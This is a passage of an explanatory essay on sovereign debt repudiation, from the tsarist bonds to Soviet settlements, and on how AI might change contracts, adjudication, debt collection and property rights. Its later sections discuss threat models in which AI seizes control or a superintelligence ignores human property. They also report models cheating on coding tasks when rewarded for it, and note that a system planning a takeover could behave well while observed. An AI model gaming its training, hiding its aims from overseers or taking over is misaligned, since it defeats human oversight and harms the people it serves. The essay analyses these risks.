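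Landon-Lane and Oosterlinck (2005), in *Hope springs eternal*, tested this kind of explanation by separating movements in the Russian bond from those in the French bond market as a whole. In 1918 the large movements mostly followed news about bailouts, and in 1919 they followed negotiations with the Soviets and the fortunes of the White armies. Economists call this a "peso problem", in which prices reflect a large event that investors reasonably think possible but that never happens, so the prices can look wrong in hindsight even though they were reasonable at the time.

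The bond's price did not always move as events would suggest, though. It rose strongly after the Bolsheviks killed the tsar, for instance, and fell on the day Kolchak's army captured the city of Perm. The bond also hardly traded in some months, so a holder selling a large number might not have got the quoted price.

### Who inherits a state's debts

The usual rule in international law is that a country's debts survive a change of government. Britain and France appealed to this rule in March 1918, when they declared that no authority in Russia could repudiate the tsar's obligations. If a country breaks up, its successors are supposed to share the debt fairly, though they can disagree for decades about how to divide it.

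Soviet negotiators replied that a people which had freed itself from despotism didn't have to repay the despot's debts. This is an early version of the "odious debt" argument, which holds that a nation doesn't owe what its rulers borrowed to oppress it. The argument has some moral force, especially for loans that the tsar used to crush opponents. But the Soviets undermined it by claiming the tsar's gold and bank accounts abroad while refusing his debts. They also showed little interest in separating odious loans from those that had built railways.

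The lenders had no court to enforce the rule, because the Soviet state was immune from lawsuits in national courts. "Is there any court of justice to hear my claim??" an engineer asked the British Foreign Office in 1951. Investors depended on their own governments, which had other priorities. British manufacturers wanted to sell to Russia at a time of mass unemployment, and Prime Minister David Lloyd George reminded his cabinet that the industrial Midlands were pressing for trade, not repayment.

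### Two pence in the pound

In 1986 the Soviet Union settled with Britain. Denza, who helped negotiate the agreement as a Foreign Office lawyer, and Poulsen describe the terms. Britain could pay its claimants out of tsarist money frozen in British banks since the revolution, and Moscow received £2.65 million of it. Each side dropped its claims against the other. By 1993 British claimants had received £62.4 million, or 55% of the face value of their bonds and lost property. After inflation, this was about 2% of what Russia had owed them. A family with a £100 bond would have received £55, which bought roughly what £2 had bought in 1917.

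The figure was low partly because the Soviets were claiming £2.05 billion from Britain for damage its forces did in the Russian civil war, and British government lawyers had privately concluded that most of the intervention was illegal. Waiting also made things worse. Britain had proposed nearly the same deal in 1939 but held out for a small extra payment.

French bondholders did no better. Russia agreed in 1996 and 1997 to pay France $400 million. In 2009, answering Raoult's *Question écrite n° 50397*, the French government called this a complete and final settlement between the two states. The deputy Briane, in *Question écrite n° 47244*, cited estimates that bondholders would get 0.17% of the updated value of all the Russian bonds placed in France, or 1% of the value of those still in circulation.

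Recovery depended heavily on nationality:

| Holders | What they received | Where the money came from |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Full repayment | The Japanese government, which bought the bonds |
| Italian | About half of face value, in Italian state bonds | The Italian government |
| German | A promise of payment in 1918; how much reached them is unclear | Russian gold, until Germany lost the war |
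| British | About 2% after inflation, from 1987 to 1993 | Frozen tsarist accounts |
| French | 1% or less, by the estimates Briane cited | The Russian government |

Force worked only in the German case. Germany's army had advanced deep into Russia, and the Soviets shipped gold to Berlin within months of repudiating everyone's loans.

The United States never reached a settlement with Moscow over the Tsarist bonds its citizens held. In 2025 the American fund Noble Capital sued Russia for $225.8 billion over them. Russia's lawyers replied that neither the Soviet Union nor modern Russia had ever accepted responsibility for such debts (Aris, 2026, *Russia demands US fund withdraw $225.8bn Tsarist bond lawsuit or face dismissal*).

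### Debts that outlived the Soviet Union

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, it owed foreign lenders roughly $70 billion. The republics first agreed to divide the debt, but Russia then took on nearly all of it in exchange for the Soviet Union's assets abroad. In 2000, commercial banks accepted a cut of more than a third in what they were owed, but Russia finished repaying its main government creditors in 2006, ahead of schedule, and made the last payment on Soviet debt in 2017.

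Germany took even longer to settle bonds it had sold in 1924 and 1930. Hitler's government stopped paying, and in 1953 West Germany agreed with its creditors to resume payments on easier terms. It could defer some of the overdue interest until Germany reunified, which then seemed unlikely. Germany reunified in 1990 and made the last payment on 3 October 2010.

West Germany and post-Soviet Russia both accepted their predecessors' debts when they needed good relations with the lenders. West Germany wanted credit and full sovereignty, and the victorious powers could offer both. Russia in the 1990s needed loans from the International Monetary Fund and Western governments, and those governments held much of the Soviet debt. The tsar's bondholders had much less to offer. So Russia took on nearly all of the Soviet Union's foreign debt that decade but paid only a token sum on the tsarist debt.

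The need for credit also explains the timing of the British settlement. The Soviet Union wanted to borrow in London in the 1980s because its oil revenue was falling, but the Treasury and the Bank of England wouldn't let it issue sterling bonds until it had dealt with the old ones. Needing credit hadn't been enough to produce a settlement in the 1920s. Facing famine in 1921, the Soviets offered to recognise some pre-war debts in return for loans, but talks at the Genoa conference of 1922 collapsed. The Allies insisted that Russia acknowledge its debts before they lent anything, while the Soviets wanted diplomatic recognition first and presented a claim for war damage almost twice as large as the Allies' own claim.

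Ideology helped bring about the repudiation, but it seems to have mattered less than one might expect. At Genoa, the economist John Maynard Keynes remarked that "Bolshevik doctrine is cheap", because he thought the Soviets would give it up for suitable economic terms.

Economists would call the Soviet Union's need for credit a *reputation* motive, meaning that a government pays its old debts so that people will lend to it again. There is mixed evidence that this motive is strong. Portugal repudiated one set of loans in 1834 and settled only in 1891, after a long boycott by French bondholders. Oosterlinck also cites research that found countries that defaulted in the 1930s got no worse terms in the 1970s, although another study found that countries that had rescheduled their loans paid much higher rates soon afterwards. The Soviet Union restored its reputation in London for about 2% of the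 original debt, paid from accounts it couldn't use anyway.

### Revolutions as a guide to AI

The French nobility kept quite a lot of its capital after the Revolution, though people who expect AI to sweep away old claims sometimes imply that it kept little. Many nobles who stayed in France kept their land. Those who fled generally lost theirs, but in 1825 the restored monarchy granted the former owners almost a billion francs in compensation. The revolutionaries also recognised the king's debts at first, and wrote off two thirds of the public debt only in 1797.

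This is limited comfort, because the nobles' compensation depended on their side returning to power. If AI systems seized control from humanity, humans might never regain it. The AI systems also might not need human labour, whereas every revolutionary government has needed farmers, soldiers and clerks.

The comparison can also mislead in the other direction. Revolutionaries take property by force, but people could lose theirs to advanced AI while every court stayed open. A closer parallel would be if a few French nobles had made the law so complicated that they could take the other nobles' estates by due process. In a modern version, majority shareholders might use AI lawyers that small investors couldn't match to buy them out at a low price. The revolutions of 1789 and 1917 offer little evidence on the wider dispute over whether owners would keep their claims in such an economy.

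Choosing those two revolutions also biases the comparison, because it leaves out the Soviet Union, which collapsed abruptly but whose foreign debt mostly survived.

### Would rulers with advanced AI need lenders?

Suppose a new authority came to power with the help of advanced AI, whether a government, a company or the AI systems themselves. If its AI could produce nearly everything it wanted, it wouldn't need to borrow, and the threat that led Moscow to negotiate in 1986 wouldn't work. Creditors couldn't send an army either if the authority had better weapons. The Bolshevik newspaper's argument about weak creditors would be much stronger than it was in 1917.

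There are also reasons to expect the new authority to pay old debts. Chips, power stations and data centres cost a great deal before they earn anything, so an authority that expected to be rich later might be especially keen to borrow now. It would also need suppliers unless it could make everything at home. Soviet Russia had plenty of oil and gold in the ground but still needed foreign machinery and medicine. The authority could keep its new promises while refusing old ones, but trading partners might worry that it would eventually refuse their contracts too.

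Paying old debts might also be cheap. If a country's debt equals a year's output and the economy then grows tenfold while the debt stays the same, the debt equals about five weeks' output. The Bolsheviks, by contrast, had a ruined economy and could hardly have serviced the debt they inherited. But this argument applies only to debts fixed in money. Shares and land could grow in value with the economy, which would make a state more tempted to seize them.

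The authority would have more reason to honor old debts if it had rivals. If several countries had comparable AI, each would have reason to keep the others' trust, and Russia in the 1990s would be a reasonable guide. A single authority that expected never to need anyone's cooperation would not have that reason. Even the Bolsheviks spared small savers, at least on paper, probably because they needed the support of people who had little. An elected government with advanced AI would still need those people's votes, but rulers with no elections to win and no use for workers or soldiers would not need their support.

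## Contracts made, judged and collected by AI systems

AI could change enforcement by taking over work that lenders, judges and collectors now do. This would not require a decree like the one the Bolsheviks used to stop the enforcement of old debts. Kolt expects AI agents to play three roles in the legal system. They will be *subjects* of law, because they will do things the law forbids or requires. They will be *consumers* of law when they make contracts and try to have them enforced. They will be *producers and enforcers* of law when they draft statutes, decide cases or pursue people who break the rules.

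AI systems can make, judge and collect on a single small contract. Suppose that in January 2027 a man in Ohio asks his AI agent to replace a broken furnace and spend no more than $3,000. The agent bargains with the seller's AI and agrees to pay $4,800 in 24 monthly instalments of $200. The man doesn't read the contract. When he notices the total, he decides to pay only $3,000, so he stops after the fifteenth instalment. The seller says he still owes $1,800.

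### Did he agree to $4,800?

His first defence would be that he never agreed to the price, but this argument has long been weak in American law. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, allows two computer programs to form a contract even if no person knew what the programs were doing.

In 2024, UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, completed a template for national laws that covers contracts made with AI and deals between machines, according to the UN Information Service (2024). The template binds nobody until a country enacts it, but more than 100 jurisdictions have adopted an older UNCITRAL text on electronic commerce. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a new effort to spread UNCITRAL's more recent texts.

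Under the template, a court can't reject a contract merely because no person reviewed it. Unless the parties agree otherwise, whatever an automated system does counts as the act of the person using it, even if the result was unexpected. Countries can add an optional rule that would help the man in Ohio. Under that rule, the seller couldn't rely on the agent's promise if the man couldn't reasonably have expected his agent to make it and the seller knew or should have known that. The man would have a good case if his agent had mentioned the $3,000 limit during the negotiation.

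But if the seller's AI received that information and no human at the company saw it, it is unclear whether the seller knew. Singapore's highest court dealt with a similar problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020).

In April 2017, an oversight by staff at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, cut its pricing program off from outside prices. B2C2, a trading firm, had programmed its software to quote a preset price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, whenever it detected too few orders. Quoine's system began closing other customers' positions automatically and bought ether for them at B2C2's price, about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether worth roughly 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

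Quoine relied on the doctrine of *unilateral mistake*, under which a court can undo a contract if one side was badly mistaken about it and the other side knew. No human trader made these deals on either side, so four of the five judges examined the state of mind of B2C2's programmer. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) explains that they asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* adds that the doctrine also required him to have acted to take advantage of the mistake, and that these judges considered what he knew from the time of programming until the contract was formed. The majority found that he had no such knowledge, so Quoine was liable for reversing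 the trades.

The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have used a different test. According to Singapore Law Review's *Algorithmic Contracts*, he thought a court could set the contract aside if a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would have seen that something had gone fundamentally wrong.

The majority's test suits B2C2's software, which always gave the same output for the same input, so its programmer had in effect chosen the price in advance. The test works poorly for the furnace sale, because whoever built the seller's AI probably never thought about a customer with a $3,000 limit, and the AI worked out its offer during the conversation. If courts look only at what the programmer knew, a company could avoid "knowing" anything by leaving its sales to AI. Mance's test would prevent this, and UNCITRAL's optional rule is close to Mance's test because it depends on what the seller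 should have known.

Consumer protection law might help the man more. American lenders generally have to disclose the cost of credit before a consumer commits to it, and a court would have to decide whether showing the terms to his software was enough. UNCITRAL's template leaves such duties in place and doesn't excuse a company from them because it used an automated system. If these arguments fail, he probably owes the $1,800. He might then have a claim against the company that supplied his agent, but not against the agent itself, since an AI system can't currently own property or be a party to a lawsuit.

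### Proving what the programs agreed

Much of this dispute depends on whether anyone has altered the record of the negotiation. The seller can protect the record with a *digital signature*. The seller keeps a secret number, called a private key, and publishes a related number, called a public key. Software computes a short fingerprint of the record and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check whether the signature matches the record, and it won't match if someone has changed $3,000 to $4,800.

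The method is secure only if nobody can forge a signature, for example by calculating the private key from the public one. Someone who could do this could produce a contract with any price and date, and its signature would pass every check.

This is why the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 could matter for legal records. The companies say that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. In their statement, they don't name any algorithms or mention signatures, property titles or bank accounts. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed on the discovery, advised people to assume that the warning covers anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two families of methods behind most digital signatures (post quoted in Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

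Prince's advice about what to replace doesn't show that anyone can forge a signature today. British officials see no immediate threat. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) reads the companies' statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic "apocalypse" is imminent.

Even a complete break would affect some kinds of property much more than others:

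| Record | What the owner's claim rests on | What a forger of signatures might do |
|---|---|---|
| House title | The county's register | File a false deed, which a court could cancel |
| Bank balance | The bank's own ledger | Impersonate a customer and order payments, which the bank might be able to reverse |
| Electronic loan contract | The agreement itself; the signature is only evidence of it | Produce a false version, which a judge would compare with other evidence |
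| Bitcoin | The ability to sign | Take the coins, with no registrar to restore them |

Even if the signature failed, the man could hardly deny that there was a contract, because he has the furnace in his basement and made fifteen payments of $200. The failure would mainly make it harder to prove the details, such as whether his agent mentioned the limit.

Contracts that somebody may need to prove in 2056 are a bigger worry. The custodian of an old file can sign it again with a newer method, which shows that the file existed while the old method was still secure. But the custodian has to do this before the old method fails, because afterwards nobody can tell from the signature alone whether a contract dated 2027 is genuine. Secret documents are even harder to protect. The National Security Agency (NSA) warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, and a better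 method adopted in 2030 won't protect what they copied in 2026.

Anthropic and OpenAI have moved the deadline for switching their own systems to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight large technology companies urged everyone else to switch as soon as possible. A record that must last thirty years may need more than one switch. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers used an AI model to significantly weaken HAWK, a proposed signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No production system was affected. Still, Otto's *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) seems right that readiness now depends more on being able to change methods quickly than on trusting any one of them.

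### A judge that follows the rule every time

If the seller sues, an AI may help decide the case. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of an April 2026 lecture by law professor Eric Posner, cites surveys in which most federal judges report using AI tools in some way. One appeals judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, though the answer didn't decide the case.

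Posner and Shivam Saran have tested what might happen if AI decided cases itself. Their first study, *Judge AI* (2025), gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 federal judges. Some versions made the defendant more sympathetic, and some made the lower court's decision fit precedent better. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy didn't. The judges showed the opposite pattern. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model behave more like a human judge, but none worked.

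Judges rarely hear war crimes appeals, so the second study used a car accident in which a badly injured passenger sues the friend who was driving. Her pain and suffering amount to $750,000, but Kansas caps such damages at $250,000, and Nebraska doesn't. The judge has to decide which state's law applies. A judge in Wyoming must use the law of the state where the accident happened, while a judge in South Dakota must use the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experiment took to be the state where both friends lived.

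The experiment also varied where the accident happened and which friend was more sympathetic, making eight versions in all. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, ran GPT-5 on each version 25 times. GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs. The 61 federal judges who had faced the same case did so 52% of the time, about the same as chance.

The law required the cap in 46% of the judges' cases, but they applied it in only 31%. Posner and Saran suggest that many judges were reluctant to leave a badly injured woman with a third of her damages. The judges avoided the cap more often under South Dakota's standard, which leaves more room for judgment, than under Wyoming's strict rule.

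An AI judge of this kind would show the man in Ohio little leniency, but would also hold the seller to every proof and disclosure requirement. It would probably be a poor choice for anyone who wants a judge to rewrite a contract because circumstances have changed, as one did for ALCOA.

Other researchers trust language models much less. Jonathan Choi calls them "unreliable judges" in the title of a paper. Posner and Saran's summary of his experiments says that the models were highly sensitive to how a question was worded and often disagreed with one another. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found that some models gave inconsistent answers to the same question in up to half of the disputes tested. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), models taking the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber averaged 72% on factual correctness but less than 40% on legal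 reasoning. Examiners said one model's answer "looks legitimate until you read it carefully."

Models have improved since these tests. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme used GPT-4o and others of its generation, and Posner and Saran found that only older models without step-by-step reasoning did slightly worse than the human judges on their accident case. But the experimenters had fixed the answer to that case in advance. Choi also objects that repeated runs of a model lack the variety of a group of people, and 200 runs of GPT-5 are more like asking one judge 200 times than asking 200 judges. The evidence is therefore good that recent models can apply a clear rule consistently, but it is much weaker for disputes where the law is vague, such as whether a seller "should have known" about a customer's limit.

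*Prompting from the bench* (2025) found that language models' answers about the ordinary meaning of words were at best moderately correlated with people's. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein conclude in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) that the models aren't yet fit for use in judges' chambers.

Kolt warns of a "legal monoculture". Because a few companies make the best models, the same one might draft a law, advise both parties and decide their case. Even if that model were excellent, it could misread a clause on the same day in every court that uses it, whereas a human judge's mistake affects one courtroom until a higher court corrects it. Kolt also worries that AI agents might write or enforce rules in their own favour.

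Conversely, changing the model might change the law, so a borrower would want to know which model was going to read the contract. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems advised on whether to break a contract when a better offer came along and the other side could be fully compensated. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so in only 3.9% of cases. The models were giving advice rather than judging disputes, and lawyers have long disagreed about this question too.

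### Who chooses the arbitrator?

AI could decide debt cases in private arbitration before it does in court, because the parties can agree to it without waiting for a legislature. The American Arbitration Association launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025, starting with construction disputes that the parties argue entirely in writing. The AI analyses the claims and evidence and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews before issuing. Posner notes that such platforms promise faster and much cheaper decisions.

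A low price would attract lenders with thousands of small claims. Many consumer contracts already require arbitration, and American courts can overturn an arbitrator's award only on narrow grounds. The lender also writes the contract, so if models differ as much as Vanderbilt's experiment suggests, it could test several on its old cases and name the most favourable one as arbitrator.

Something similar has happened with human arbitrators. The National Arbitration Forum handled large numbers of credit card debt cases. It stopped taking new consumer cases in 2009, after Minnesota's attorney general accused it of hiding its ties to the debt collection industry.

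In the lecture, Posner also pointed out that an AI's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. That makes a biased AI arbitrator harder to detect. For cases that could go either way, Posner wants "a human to flip the coin", so that people can at least argue with the person who decided.

### Which debts are worth collecting?

In 2020 the Pew Charitable Trusts reported that, where data existed, more than 70% of debt lawsuits in American courts over the previous decade had ended in a *default judgment*, which usually means that the defendant didn't respond and the creditor won automatically. Fewer than 10% of defendants had a lawyer, while nearly all creditors did. Some of these defendants would have had a good defence, such as that the creditor had waited too long to sue, but courts often ignore this defence unless the defendant raises it.

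AI could help both sides. A collector could use it to prepare lawsuits and search for debtors' assets, and a debtor could use it to understand the summons, find a defence and file an answer on time. Suppose that a collector recovers 40% of what courts award it, since many debtors have little to take. An undefended suit costs it $300 and always succeeds. A defended suit costs $1,000 and succeeds 60% of the time. One debtor in ten puts up a defence. Now suppose that AI cuts the collector's costs to $100 and $300, or that AI help leads six debtors in ten to defend themselves, or both. These numbers are invented, but they show how the two effects interact:

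| Who uses AI | Share of suits the collector wins | Smallest debt worth suing over |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 96% | About $960 |
| Only the collector | 96% | About $310 |
| Only debtors | 76% | About $2,370 |
| Both | 76% | About $720 |

In the third row, the man in Ohio could probably keep his $1,800, because suing him would cost more than it brought in. In the other rows, he should expect a lawsuit. When both sides use AI, the collector wins less often but can still profitably pursue smaller debts than before. But if the collector won only 30% of defended suits, the smallest debt worth pursuing would be about $950, nearly the same as without AI.

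Debt collectors will probably adopt AI before debtors do, since they handle thousands of similar cases and profit directly from each improvement. Debtors have to know that AI help exists and trust it. Bad help can also hurt them, since courts have already punished some people for submitting AI-written filings that cite invented cases.

AI would also make collectors more persistent. Many debtors now escape payment because the creditor loses track of them or gives up. Software could renew every judgment before it lapsed and check every week whether the debtor had a new employer. The translator who lost her clients to AI in 2029 and still owed $46,000 might have nothing a collector could take that year. If she found work in 2036, an AI collector might apply for part of her wages before her second payday.

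Cheaper enforcement is the main reason to doubt that old debts will go uncollected after advanced AI arrives. If legislatures leave the rules alone, creditors will be able to collect more of what they are owed. The change would be largest for credit cards and other unsecured loans, because a mortgage lender can already take the house. But AI can't collect from someone with no income or property, and it doesn't remove bankruptcy protection.

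Enforcement doesn't always need a court. Some American car lenders already install devices that let them stop a borrower's car from starting after a missed payment. A seller could similarly shut off an internet-connected furnace in January, within minutes of a missed payment. Kolt's warning about "perfect enforcement" applies here, because an immediate penalty leaves people no time to challenge the rule behind it.

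Delay also gives legislatures time to act. Foreclosure was slow enough for Minnesota's moratorium to reach the Blaisdells in time, but the law would have come too late if their lender had been able to lock them out on the day they first missed a payment.

On the other hand, a state might be able to pause automated collection quickly by ordering a few companies to change their software, instead of waiting for thousands of lenders and sheriffs to learn about a new law. But Kolt points out that the companies behind AI agents could direct them to enforce some laws and ignore others. A moratorium would protect borrowers only if those companies obeyed it.

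## Whether shares and savings would keep their owners in an economy run by AI

The 41-year-old borrower also has savings, say $200,000 in an index fund. Her stake in the fund's companies is worth something only while directors, brokers and courts treat it as hers.

The state makes them do so partly because it relies on people like her. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that governments need their citizens' taxes, labour and military service. Even a dictatorship needs people to staff its police, and those people can refuse an order. If AI did the work and the fighting, a government would risk much less by neglecting small savers or taking what they have.

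Some people expect shares to matter more than ever in an economy run by AI, while others expect superintelligence to ignore human property altogether. Even if owners keep all their shares, the shares might give them no influence and be worth too little to cover their needs.

### Why shares could become more valuable

A popular argument holds that money will matter more after AGI, contrary to what people who expect AGI often say. Today, someone with $100 million who wants a scientific breakthrough has to find unusually talented people, many of whom have other plans, and persuade them to work on it. Once an AI can do the research, anyone who can pay for the computing power can run a thousand copies of it. Money would then buy results far more easily, while people without money would have lost the wages and bargaining power that came from their work.

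In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander discusses a version of this argument from the blog No Set Gauge. In that version, AI would found and run companies, so nobody could get rich by starting one. Everyone would have about equally good AI advice on investing, so all fortunes would grow at the same rate. Whoever was rich when AI took over the work would stay rich indefinitely, and so would their heirs. The woman would keep her fund and might live very well, but she would never catch up with anyone who started out richer.

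Accumulating capital has tended to lower the return on it and raise wages, because a worker with two hands gets little use out of a third hammer. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) explain that robots that could do every job would break this pattern, because they would stay useful however many there were. The share of income that goes to owners of capital, historically 20% to 40% in rich countries, would then approach 100%. They expect the dividends from an index fund to rise, but are less hopeful about ordinary houses, which don't help anyone to build or run robots.

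This argument depends on AI replacing almost all human work. If some essential jobs still needed people, abundant cheap machines would make those people more valuable, and wages might even become a larger share of income than they are now. Labour's share of American GDP has stayed at around 60% for over a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues. If it stayed there after AI had taken over most office work, the argument would look wrong.

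The argument also assumes that the law would still protect owners. It explains why a share in a robot factory would be valuable to whoever holds it, but that value would also give someone more powerful than the owner a reason to take it.

### Slow change and old institutions

One reason to expect the law to survive is that society usually takes a long time to absorb a new technology. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with electricity, the car and the internet (Thompson 2026, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*).

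They divide the process into invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from a review in Jotwell, a journal in which law professors recommend scholarship, building a new language model is invention, turning it into a better legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool is diffusion. If diffusion takes decades, courts and legislatures can deal with problems as they come up, much as they did with cars. The woman would then retire in an economy that still needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and her shares would be about as safe as they are now.

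This view depends on AI being adopted slowly, so even very fast progress in the laboratory doesn't refute it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, its proponents found it strange that interest in their essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed, because one product should hardly change anyone's forecast. An impressive model shouldn't change it much either. The view would be much harder to defend if, within a few years, companies and governments let AI make most of their important decisions or control their weapons.

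Kulveit and colleagues think competition will push companies and governments to hand decisions over to AI. A company that insists on human approval for every decision may lose to one that doesn't, and a government may fear that its rivals' armies will overtake its own. Earlier technologies took decades to spread despite fierce competition. But factories had to wait for people to learn to use electric motors, whereas an AI system may be able to learn a company's procedures itself.

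### AI that follows the rules it was given

Alexander has also described how property could survive a much faster transition, in a comment on Simon Lermen's January 2026 essay *On Owning Galaxies*. Lermen argues that superintelligence would wipe out human property rights. His title refers to the idea that shares in AI companies might one day buy their owners moons and galaxies.

AI companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Alexander guesses the companies will keep using these documents to instruct models to serve users well, obey national law and defer to some kind of corporate board, which the government may join. A good remote worker would get similar instructions. Alexander doubts anyone would have time to replace these instructions between the first AI that can do a good remote worker's job and the first superintelligence. The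 people in charge would also be rich and would mostly like things as they are. So money and property might continue because nobody had abolished them.

He offers this as one possible scenario, and says that nobody gets anything if AI turns out to be *misaligned*, meaning that it pursues goals its makers didn't intend. Other commenters thought misalignment much more likely than he did. One said that models still cheated at programming tasks, which suggested that they hadn't absorbed their rules. Alexander conceded that current models aren't fully aligned, but said that if people survive, it may be because companies kept using this method and made it work. Someone else argued that models cheat on code because training has rewarded them for it, and that they generally follow their rules elsewhere. This is only partly reassuring, since a company might also reward an AI for the money it makes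 on investments.

The commenters also asked what would stop a chief executive from secretly rewriting the rules. Alexander replied that the executive would have to replace the staff who train the models with loyal and extremely competent people. They would then have to retrain every important model, probably over months, without anyone telling the government. He compared this with a hospital director trying to get the hospital to poison the 1% of patients the director dislikes. This is a good answer to fears of a lone plotter, but a weaker one to another commenter's worry that a whole company might train its AI to serve the company at everyone else's expense, because colleagues would then have less reason to object.

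Even an AI that always obeyed the law might do little to protect the woman's savings. Lermen notes that OpenAI's rules at the time required models not to act as "an enforcer of laws or morality". An AI that would never steal her shares might therefore do nothing to stop somebody else from stealing them. If a legislature voted to transfer her fund to the state, a law-abiding AI would carry out the transfer.

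Much would then depend on who could change the law and whose orders the AI put first. In his earlier essay, Alexander suggested that the American government ask companies to have their models side with the government over the company when the two conflict. He thought this would be easy to arrange now and could have enormous consequences later.

His scenario would become less believable if AI systems broke explicit rules more often as they grew more capable, or if a company were caught training its models on instructions it had kept out of the published document.

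### Property that nobody has to respect

Lermen points out that someone always has to back property rights with force. He calls them entries in government databases, which the powerful already routinely ignore. The Aztecs had a lot of gold, and the Spanish took it because they had better weapons. Likewise, he argues, a chief executive whose superintelligence obeyed only him wouldn't step down just because the board had a legal right to dismiss him. A superintelligence with its own goals would have even less reason to defer to a document. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares human property claims to waving a crayon message on an index card at the sea.

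Index fund shares are especially easy to seize. Whoever took the Russian nobility's land had to send people to occupy it, but a new ruler could transfer millions of Americans' shares by changing the records of a few intermediaries. The law review article *Governing Through Owners* argues that formal property rights often make owners more vulnerable to the state, although governments usually promote these rights as a way to protect owners.

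Lermen adds that a superintelligence might not need to break the law to take people's property, since it could probably persuade them to sign it away. He doesn't expect a benevolent superintelligence to preserve today's distribution of wealth either, because he considers that distribution arbitrary. The woman would then lose her privileged claim on the companies, but would presumably still live comfortably.

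However, those with the power to take others' property may choose not to. Diermeier, Egorov and Sonin (2013), in *Endogenous Property Rights*, built a mathematical model of a society in which some people can't veto the redistribution of wealth. In the model, those people still unite to protect one another's property, because each expects to suffer later if the others lose theirs. Guive Assadi applies a similar idea to AI in *The case for AI property rights*. If expropriation becomes normal, everyone has to worry about being next, so even a strong party may prefer to leave weaker parties' property alone.

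Lermen answers that AIs might respect one another's property but not that of humans. As Mowshowitz notes, powerful groups have often done this in the past, seizing the wealth of a rich but powerless minority while still respecting their own members' property. In Diermeier and colleagues' model, people defend others who are in a similar position to themselves, and an AI might not see a human pensioner that way. AIs would have more reason to fear that their own property would be seized next, and so to defend hers, if they held shares in the same companies, through the same registers, and relied on the same courts. This is one reason some people want to give AI systems a stake in the law.

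Lermen's view is difficult to test in advance. The most relevant evidence against it would be AI systems repeatedly leaving valuable assets alone when they had real, unsupervised chances to take them, along with some way of checking why they did so. Good behaviour in a laboratory test is weaker evidence, because a system that planned to take over later would also behave well while people could still switch it off.

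### Landlords in the age of steam

Even if the law holds and nobody steals anything, the woman's share of total wealth might still shrink because she owns the wrong things. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowning aristocrats held most of the capital in Europe and controlled its politics, so they seemed well placed to own the factories and railways. Some profited from coal or city land. But over the next century or two, new industrial fortunes overtook many of theirs, often peacefully, because much of the growth came from kinds of capital they didn't own or understand.

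An index fund is meant to spare an investor from guessing which company will win, since it buys shares in successful companies as they grow. Alexander recalls that the computing revolution didn't make IBM's shareholders rich and that the internet didn't do much for Yahoo's. He thinks broad index funds are safer than bets on particular AI companies.

But a fund that tracks listed companies can only buy what is for sale on a stock exchange. The share of American corporate capital in private companies rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% in 2025, according to Trammell and Patel. One reason is that the value of many companies now lies in technology that outsiders can't easily assess, and explaining it to them may reveal its secrets. Trammell and Patel expect the trend to continue, other things being equal. If a few people came to own nearly everything, a company would have little reason to list its shares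 to raise money from everyone else. But they say AI could also reverse the trend by making such technology easier to value or small savings easier to pool.

Anthropic provided a good test when it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) reports that the company will enter the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies, on 21 December. Business Standard's *Anthropic may take longer than SpaceX to join major stock indexes* (2026) gave 11 December as the likely date for the broader Russell 1000. Terzo (2026) explains in *He Wants Anthropic in His S&P 500 401(k)* that an S&P 500 rule could keep the company out of that index for at least a year.

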